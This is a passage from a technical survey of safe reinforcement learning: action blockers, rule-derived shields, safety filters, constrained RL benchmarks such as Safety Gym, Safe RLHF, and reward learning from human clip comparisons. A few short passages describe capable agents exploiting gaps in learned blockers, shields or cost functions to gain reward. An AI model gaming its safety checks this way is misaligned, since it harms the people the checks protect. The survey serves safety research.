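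This is a problem for a general agent, because a more competent agent makes the mistakes its blocker has to learn from less often, which raises $\rho$. Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes deliberately, for example with an agent trained in simulation to cause them. This could help a lot with a simulation-trained agent. Engineers can start every episode next to the socket, and if software can recognise the accident, labelling it takes almost no human effort. But Saunders and colleagues also point out that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

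### Blockers that look ahead

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, had their agent plan with a learned model of its environment early in training, while a person supervised at most 1,000 steps. In DeepMind's island gridworld, the agent entered the water 22 times, compared with 157 times for an agent that had a blocker but no model. In a smaller grid, the figures were 7 and 54. The better of the two blockers had caught every dangerous action in held-out test data from the island, so the 22 accidents suggest that the agent got into situations the test data didn't represent, even in a world this small.

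*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses catastrophes that cannot be prevented at the last moment. In one task, a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and it needs about 13 steps to brake from full speed. Before each action, the system uses the learned model to predict where the current policy will lead, and several blockers rate the predicted states. If the estimated danger is too high, a planner takes over and steers away. The original scheme worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when it had to brake early. The look-ahead version came close to zero catastrophes in both cases.

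Labelling took three to five hours at about 0.1 seconds per label. Xu and colleagues kept it short by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and by hiding the penalty for collisions so that it would keep colliding, which kept $\rho$ low in the cost formula. With a real socket, a person would have had to stop each attempted collision. The look-ahead also has to be long enough for the task, and the researchers chose its length by hand.

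### Shields computed from rules

Designers who can state the danger exactly don't need a person's examples. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write it in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as $G$ ("at every step from now on") and $X$ ("at the next step"). One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Part of the specification reads

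$$G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\text{level}<100)\;\wedge\;G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big).$$

The designers also supply an abstraction, which is a coarse model of everything the environment might do. Here it consists mainly of the limits on the flow. A program then combines the rules and the abstraction into a game. The environment chooses any water level the abstraction allows, the controller chooses a valve position, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program finds the set $W$ of states from which the controller can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The resulting component, called a shield, permits exactly the actions that keep the game inside $W$.

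The game for the tank has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit is derived from the rules, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. The shield therefore acts well before any overflow and doesn't require data from earlier overflows.

A shield can limit the agent to a list of safe actions, or it can correct an unsafe choice before the agent acts on it. Correction works even on a finished policy, without retraining. But an agent whose unsafe choices are always corrected may never learn to avoid them, so here too the shield has to stay on after training.

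Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a water tank, two gridworlds, a simulated car and Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. The shielded agents kept to the rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones, often learning faster. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers from the simulator's state, which a real kitchen doesn't have. The researchers say the main downside of shields is that someone must already have an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the environment does something the model rules out, the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

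### Safety filters and the theorem of 2025

Robotics engineers use safety filters, which are similar to the shield but work with continuous quantities such as speed and position instead of a finite abstraction. Some filters simulate the next few seconds before each action. Others slow the robot down smoothly as it nears the edge of a region known to be safe. Reachability filters calculate the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe, then keep it inside that set.

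Many researchers assumed that such interference must make the agent worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states within which the agent can remain forever without failure, and let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep it there. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns every proposed action into a safe one and leaves safe actions alone:

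$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for all } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for all } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Suppose that an agent trains with this filter in place and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest value achievable there. The theorem states that the agent and filter together never fail and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original environment. The main step of the proof is short. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

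$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a),$$

because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. The agent therefore faces the same choice as one that had known the safety rule all along.

The theorem's comparison is with the best *safe* policy, so it excludes the small amount of reward the kitchen robot loses when a filter forbids breaking the vase. The theorem also doesn't cover how long training takes.

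The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside $\Omega^*$, that the environment's rules don't change, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. It depends most on the last condition, under which an action counts as safe only if the probability of eventual failure is exactly zero. In a kitchen with a toddler, there may be no such actions, and then $\Omega^*$ is empty. A usable filter would have to accept some risk, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

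Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection for safe RL. In the first, the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. In the second, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a walled square. Calculating $\Omega^*$ exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations had 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second. So the team used RL to train a fallback policy to keep the car safe and a network to estimate how safe each state is.

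They built two filters from these. The first used only the network's estimate and let some violations through, though fewer than the two unfiltered comparison methods did. The second simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The second filter had no violations in five runs of each task. With either filter, the car's final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

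The figure of zero applies only to the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator. This is a good use of simulation, but the dangerous trial and error still happens at that earlier stage.

### Filters that learn their own physics

Because nobody has equations for a whole kitchen, robotics researchers also build filters on world models, which are networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested several such filters on a simulated car crossing a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The existing filters let it crash. One of them checked for disagreement within an ensemble of predictions, but the disagreement stayed low even though the predictions were wrong.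 Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more cautious as the error grows, which was enough to steer the car away in time. This works only if the first few wrong predictions do no harm, and when an agent mixes two cleaning products, even the first may be harmful.

A filter can also block too many safe actions to be useful. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, note that such a filter receives only a compressed summary of the camera image. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same summary, the filter must treat them alike, so it can block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too. That violates the second half of Oh and colleagues' definition of a perfect filter. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues' filter blocked the fewest safe actions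 when they trained a separate network on safety labels alone. This method again depends on labels, and it is unclear who would supply them for every kind of danger. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter to which the user can show a picture of the situation to avoid, without retraining, but the user still has to know what the danger looks like.

### What a general agent would change

A blocker doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. The Pong Blocker worked on agents with different learning algorithms and even on one with the opposite goal, and a shield treats the agent as a black box. This is an advantage with a simulation-trained general agent, whose reasoning might be hard to follow, because the overseers would need to understand the dangers in the world but not the agent.

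But the more an agent can do, the more of those dangers there are. The water tank has one valve, so a few lines of logic cover every action. A kitchen robot can also start a fire, flood the flat or leave a knife within the toddler's reach, and an agent that can use a computer can do far more. A blocker that allowed only what its designers had shown to be safe would stop the agent from doing most of the things nobody planned for, and doing those things is the main reason to build a general agent.

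Dangerous actions are harder to block when the harm comes much later. In Xu and colleagues' puck experiment, preventing harm required predicting 13 steps ahead, which their model could do. But when a helpful robot gradually leaves its owner unable to cook, there is no single action that a blocker should have stopped.

Blocking also requires a safe alternative to the blocked action. Oh and colleagues' car could always stop, and it stayed safe once stopped. But a robot that freezes while carrying a pan of burning oil isn't safe, and probably no single fallback suits every task a general agent might perform.

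A strong optimiser tends to find inputs that a learned blocker misjudges whenever they lead to more reward. It can do this without intending to deceive, as the Road Runner agent did. A shield computed from rules has no such errors inside its model, but the agent can still gain from whatever the model leaves out.

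## Constrained reinforcement learning

A blocker checks one action at a time, but some risks add up over many actions. A kitchen robot can probably pass close to the toddler once in an evening without harm, but if it does so fifty times, it will eventually knock the child over. Constrained RL adds a limit on the total to the training problem, so the agent learns to stay within it and doesn't need a separate component to correct its actions.

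### Reward, cost and limit

A constrained MDP adds to an ordinary one the two ingredients that ActSafe also used: a cost function $C(s,a)$, which counts unsafe events, and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. The agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit. Engineers could therefore set one limit on how many plates the agent breaks and another on how often it passes close to a toddler.

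A limit on cost lets a designer specify the desired level of safety directly. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward is simpler, but the right size is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running round a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned a lot of reward but incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can't calculate the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training starts.

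### A price that rises and falls

The most common way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. Formally, it looks for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

The agent improves its policy at the current price, and then the software updates the price:

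$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises as long as the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it.

Suppose the kitchen robot has only two policies. The fast one earns 10 per evening at a cost of 50, the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 10, and the limit on average cost is 25. The fast policy alone breaks the limit, and the slow one leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused, so the best solution mixes them. If the robot uses the fast policy on a fraction $p$ of evenings, the limit requires $50p+10(1-p)\le 25$, so $p$ can be at most 0.375, and the robot then earns 7.5 on average. The corresponding penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost makes the two policies equally good: $10-50\lambda=6-10\lambda$ gives $\lambda=0.1$. The robot would always choose the fast policy at any lower penalty and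 the slow one at any higher penalty.

This makes the Lagrange multiplier unstable. Suppose it starts at zero, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.0012, and the robot always uses whichever policy is better at the current multiplier. Each round with the fast policy adds 0.03 to the multiplier, and each round with the slow one subtracts 0.018. The robot uses the fast policy for four rounds, until the multiplier reaches 0.12, and then switches back and forth. The pattern repeats every eight rounds, three of them fast, which is 37.5 per cent. So the method finds the right mixture only on average over time, because in any single round the cost is either double the limit or well below it.

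Real training changes a policy gradually, but the same tendency appears. In Achiam and colleagues' circle task, the four-legged robot roughly respected the limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its violations then rose sharply, because the penalty had settled at a level suited to a robot that could barely move. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues note that a high starting penalty isn't a general solution, since the agent may learn something new after the penalty has come down. This seems important for a general agent, which would keep acquiring abilities, because each sudden gain could bring a period of violations until the penalty rises enough.

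Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the price as an engineer would treat the setting of a heating valve. The usual update is what control engineers call integral control, because the price depends on the accumulated excess. They add terms for the present excess (proportional) and for how fast it is changing (derivative). If $e_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the excess in round $k$, a controller of this type sets

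$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big),$$

with three constants that the designer chooses. The derivative term raises the price as soon as cost starts to climb, which damps the swings. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark. Later tests disagree about how much the extra terms help. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found that they made severe violations during training less frequent, whereas *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the ordinary method even after a lot of tuning.

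### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, doesn't carry a price over from one round to the next. It calculates a new one for every update, so that each new policy should already meet the limit. First it collects episodes with the current policy $\pi_k$. From these it estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much more reward an action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and the corresponding quantity for cost, $A_C(s,a)$. Then it solves

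$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

The expectations use states visited by the old policy and actions chosen by the new one. $D_{KL}$ measures how differently the two policies act. CPO keeps it below a small $\delta$ because the estimates come from the old policy's experience and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

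Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an exact update of this type is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose the next action. This was the first guarantee about cost throughout training for neural-network policies, but it is a weak one. Eckel and colleagues later ran CPO with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, for which the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway. The bound is therefore empty as soon as $\epsilon_C$ reaches 0.07.

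In the 2017 experiments, CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. Achiam and colleagues trained a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles, and they also trained the first two to gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, whereas the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. In most tasks, the researchers also gave both algorithms early warning by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

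### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The comparison came out differently on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a harder set of tests for comparing how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while learning. Its three robots are a point that moves in a plane, a car, and a four-legged robot named Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it must also avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

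In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, each time step had a cost of 1 if the robot did anything the designers had listed as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on total cost was 25, which allowed the robot to behave unsafely 2.5 per cent of the time on average. Hitting the one vase in the easier goal tasks was not on the list, so it added no cost.

The baselines were PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost. The results below are averages over all 18 constrained environments, as a fraction of PPO's.

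| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian price | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The simple Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost, while CPO left more than half of it. This contradicts the 2017 result, although Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors that matter more in harder environments. They left out the early-warning signal used in 2017, so the test may be a little unfair to CPO.

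The Lagrangian methods lost between two thirds and three quarters of the unconstrained reward, and almost all of it with the Doggo robot. PPO and TRPO taught Doggo to walk and reach goals when trained without the safety constraint, but with a Lagrangian penalty PPO earned no reward and TRPO earned about 5 per cent of the unconstrained reward. A robot can avoid accidents by standing still, but it then fails to do its task.

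Ji and colleagues kept the cost limit of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium. They added a racing car, another four-legged robot, tasks with a speed limit, camera input, a pair of robot hands and teams of agents, and ran 16 algorithms in 54 environments. In the speed-limit tasks, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier cut cost by 98 per cent and lost 45 per cent of the reward. Navigation was harder. In the published results for 20 navigation tasks, the final policy exceeded the limit in 6 tasks for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, 11 for the PID version and 12 for CPO. In the five button tasks, no constrained algorithm earned more than 27 per cent of the reward that PPO earned without a limit. However, Ji and colleagues found that CPO's cost fluctuated less during training than the simple Lagrangian method's, so the theory behind CPO has some practical benefit.

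These results don't prove that safety and usefulness must conflict in hard tasks, because Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn against treating the scores as the best each algorithm could reach. But the methods worked well when staying safe meant moving more slowly, and much less well when the robot had to walk, avoid moving objects and finish a task at the same time. A general agent would face the second type of problem far more often.

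### What a limit on the average permits

Even when an algorithm meets its limit exactly, the result may not be what the kitchen's owner wanted. The best mixture of the two policies has an average cost of 25, but on more than a third of evenings the cost is 50. Eckel and colleagues object that a limit on average cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. If a fire counts as 2,000 units, a robot that does nothing else wrong can start one every 80 evenings and stay within the limit. Designers can give fires a higher cost, but then they have to decide how many close passes by the toddler are as bad as a fire.

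One reply is to limit how often a bad episode occurs. If the total cost may exceed 25 on at most 5 per cent of evenings, the robot can be fast on 5 per cent of them and earns 6.2. This limit ignores how bad those evenings are. Conditional value at risk accounts for this by averaging the cost over the worst fraction of episodes. If the average over the worst tenth must be at most 25, the robot can be fast on 3.75 per cent of evenings and earns 6.15. This is much stricter than the original limit, although a few evenings still cost 50.

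Designers can also set a limit for every state. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a network sets a separate penalty weight for each state, so the same cost could be penalized heavily next to the toddler and lightly in an empty corridor. Another method, a kind of safety filter, replaces each proposed action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is acceptable. With limits like these, the robot can't use careful evenings to offset later harm. But harm that builds up in small steps can stay within each limit, so a designer would probably need to limit the total as well.

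*Saute RL* aims to keep the total cost within its budget in practically every episode. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations, as SCARED did later, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. The paper compares this method with others on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal. The percentiles give the cost that the worst tenth and worst hundredth of episodes reached or exceeded.

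| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with value at risk | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The methods that limit average cost hardly changed the worst episodes, and the PID version made the worst 1 per cent worse. The method that targets the worst cases helped a lot, but one episode in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. The best result lowered the task score by only about 5 per cent. The inventors ran these tests themselves on an easy task, but the results suggest that designers should limit what they care about rather than its average.

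### Newer algorithms

The large loss of reward in Safety Gym is one of the problems that later work addresses. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, question the common belief that enforcing a limit during training must lower the final reward. They build on barrier methods, which add a term to the objective that becomes hugely negative as the agent approaches the limit. For the two-policy robot, such an objective is

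$$6+4p+\frac{1}{t}\log(15-40p),$$

where $6+4p$ is the reward, $15-40p$ is the unused part of the cost limit, and a larger $t$ means a weaker barrier. The best $p$ is $0.375-0.25/t$. With $t=1$ the robot has a cost of 15 and earns 6.5; with $t=10$ the cost is 24 and it earns 7.4. As the barrier weakens, the solution approaches the best mixture from the safe side, along what mathematicians call the central path. Milosevic and colleagues modify PPO so that its successive policies stay close to this path. They report better performance and tighter enforcement than existing algorithms that learn only from their current policy's experience.

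*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO. It shares its name with Cantelli's inequality, which states that a quantity with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds $\mu+k\sigma$ with probability at most $1/(1+k^2)$. An agent that keeps $\mu+3\sigma$ below the limit would therefore break it in at most one episode in ten, whatever the distribution of costs. *CRAX* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to make comparisons of such methods faster.

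Among these recent lines of work, the safety filter of Oh and colleagues achieved the strongest safety result on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its fallback policy had been trained in simulation beforehand. Ray and colleagues had predicted something similar in 2019. They argued that an agent with neither a model nor a memory of past experience has to keep running into danger to learn about it, so progress would probably come from agents with one or the other.

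Learned penalty weights are also used for constraints that don't involve unsafe events. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) applies one to agents whose observations an adversary can slightly distort. Earlier methods gave robustness a fixed weight in the objective. This paper instead sets a minimum for performance under the worst distortion and adjusts the weight during training.

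### Harms without a price

All these algorithms take the cost function as given. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained RL only moves the problem, because designers must still specify what people want, now in the cost function instead of the reward function. Designers who forgot to include the vase in the reward may forget to include it in the cost too.

Ray and colleagues argue that it still helps to separate what the agent should do from what it must not do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but the rule against hitting a person applies to both. They therefore conjecture that cost functions will transfer better between tasks than reward functions. This is probably the best argument for constrained RL in a general agent, because nobody could write a new set of prohibitions for each of millions of tasks. Ray and colleagues also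 suggest testing this directly by changing the task, keeping the safety rules the same, and seeing whether the agent forgets the rules while it learns.

The argument is stronger for the rule than for the software that applies it. In Safety Gym, the simulator detects exactly when two objects touch. In a real kitchen, a sensor has to detect that the robot has hit someone, and a detector that works while the robot carries plates may fail when the robot folds sheets. Other prohibitions transfer less well because they depend on the object. A rule about cutting, for example, has to let the robot cut a carrot but not a cable.

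A capable agent can exploit a gap in the cost function, as it can a gap in a shield's rules, and the constraint can even push it towards harms that nobody listed. An unlisted harm adds nothing to the cost, however heavily the listed ones are penalised. If the cost function penalises near-collisions with the toddler but not breaking the vase, a good optimiser will take the route through the vase. The agent will also tend to let the cost rise to the limit, as CPO did almost exactly. A designer who sets the limit at 25 should expect a cost of about 25 from a capable agent as a typical result, rather than a rare worst case.

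### Catastrophes too rare to measure

The cost function may be perfect and the event so rare that the agent hardly ever encounters it. Suppose that a finished policy starts a fire with probability $p$ on any evening, independently of other evenings. The probability of $n$ evenings without a fire is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

If the probability of a fire on any given evening is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent evenings falls to 5 per cent when $n=(\ln 20)/p$, or about $3/p$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers therefore need about three million evenings without a fire. One robot would take more than 8,000 years, and a thousand robots would take more than eight years. A simulator that ran a thousand evenings per second would take about 50 minutes.

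Training in simulation makes it possible to test a policy over many episodes, and this advantage grows with computing power. A Safety Gym training run for the point or car robot lasted 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If a fixed policy completed that many episodes without a failure, this would only show that its failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. The bound would not strictly apply to an agent that keeps learning, as Silver and Sutton want, because each update changes the policy slightly.

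Rare events also disrupt training. Ray and colleagues updated the point and car agents after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Suppose a fire has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each episode and a cost of 50,000. The expected cost per episode is then 50, twice the limit, but about 97 per cent of batches contain no fire. In those batches the measured cost is zero, so the Lagrangian method lowers its penalty multiplier. When a fire does occur, the measured cost jumps to at least 1,667 per episode and the multiplier rises sharply. Eckel and colleagues note that Lagrangian versions of another standard algorithm become less reliable when violations are infrequent.

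Engineers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in life, then correct the risk estimates for the oversampling. But they have to know which situations are dangerous and roughly how often they arise. For example, three million safe simulated evenings provide no evidence about the risk of an oil fire if the simulator doesn't model oil as flammable. Constrained RL should therefore scale well for harms that engineers can simulate faithfully, and more powerful simulators would directly improve it there. For other harms, running many trials mainly creates false confidence.

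### Cost functions learned from people

People can often recognise a harm that they couldn't have defined in advance. Ray and colleagues suggested learning the cost function from human data, and constrained RL has had much of its influence through this approach. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network learns from people's comparisons which behaviour they prefer.

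Ordinary RLHF asks people for a single judgement, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness themselves. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgements separately. People compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, which trained a reward model, and again for harmlessness, which trained a cost model. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, so that the cost model learned to give positive values to unsafe answers and negative values to safe ones. The Lagrangian method then raised the penalty for harm whenever the average cost was too high. After three rounds of training, with new questions designed to provoke bad answers, the share of harmful answers in the team's tests fell from about half to a few per cent, and the answers also became more helpful. Ji and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Safe RLHF*, cite it as evidence that constrained RL can make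 language models less toxic.

Like other methods that limit average cost, this one can allow some harmful answers. The problem is slightly worse here because safe answers have negative costs, so several very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. The method also relies on people who can tell whether an answer is harmful by reading it, and on a model that has learned from a huge amount of human text before people start judging its answers. An agent trained only in simulation would have no such background, so its cost model would have to learn what a burn or a frightened child looks like from the examples people label.

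*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies constrained RL to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot. The model was trained in simulated homes to find objects and pick them up. The cost counted events such as collisions and damage to fragile objects, and the Lagrangian method again set the weight of the cost penalty. Compared with the strongest earlier method, the training reduced the accumulated cost by more than four fifths, and the robot completed slightly more of its tasks.

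This is a much better trade-off between safety and reward than Doggo achieved in 2019, and in a setting closer to a real kitchen. But the model started from networks trained on human data and demonstrations, so it didn't have to learn to see, understand instructions and stay safe all at once. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that starts from nothing. The cost signal also still came from the simulator, which could check directly whether the robot had hit something.

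## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

The cost model in *Safe RLHF* used people's comparisons to learn which answers are harmful. Comparisons can also supply the reward, so nobody has to write one. This helps wherever people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it. Nobody has a formula for well-scrambled eggs, but a cook who watches the kitchen robot make two attempts can usually tell which went better.

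*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that deep RL agents could be trained with a reward learned from human comparisons of short clips. Researchers had learned rewards from human rankings before, but for much simpler tasks and often with hand-coded features. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of alternatives to the more familiar method of demonstrating the task, points out that people can often judge tasks they can't perform well themselves. For example, a person can see that a four-legged robot has fallen over without being able to steer it joint by joint.

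### The algorithm

The system has two networks, a policy and a reward model $\hat r$, which takes an observation and an action and outputs a predicted reward. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
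3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices.

The agent trains only on the reward model's predictions, so it can practise at full speed while the person works slowly.

Fitting the reward model requires a link between rewards and choices. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to prefer a clip the more reward it contains in total. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, with observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

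$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)} .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the way chess ratings predict who will win a game. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in the first clip and 2 in the second, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 73 per cent.

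People also sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The team therefore assumes that the rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers favour the first clip, so the probability becomes $0.9\times0.73+0.05$, or about 71 per cent.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.71\approx 0.35$. If the person prefers the second, it is $-\ln 0.29\approx 1.23$, and training shifts predicted reward towards the second clip. The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is confident. If the two sums differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower sum, the loss is about 3 with the allowance and would be about 10 without it, so the allowance reduces the damage from an accidental answer.

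The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. For clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every predicted reward leaves that difference unchanged, so the labels don't determine a zero point or any natural unit. The software therefore rescales the predicted rewards before the agent trains on them.

The team trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and showed the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This disagreement is a crude guide to which labels would be most useful, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

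### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent and used it only for scoring. They also blanked out clues to the reward, such as the on-screen score. Contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds per comparison, so a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. As a baseline, the team repeated the tests with a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward.

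On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human labels nearly matched training on the true reward, though learning was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to success. One four-legged robot learned better from people than from the synthetic rater, apparently because the human raters were told to prefer a robot standing upright. The human results come from a single run per task, and in two tasks the rater was one of the researchers.

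The seven Atari games were harder, and 5,500 labels gave mixed results. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on synthetic labels did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they never came close. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward, because the agent rarely overtook a car by chance and the human raters favoured any progress towards overtaking one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing to judge.

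The method is meant to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 labels given in less than an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800 labels. In these experiments the researchers did all the rating themselves, so the results don't show that someone who had never seen the algorithm could teach a backflip as quickly.

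The method needed few labels. In an Atari run, 5,500 comparisons covered about half a per cent of the agent's 50 million steps. The team estimated that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the computing about $25.

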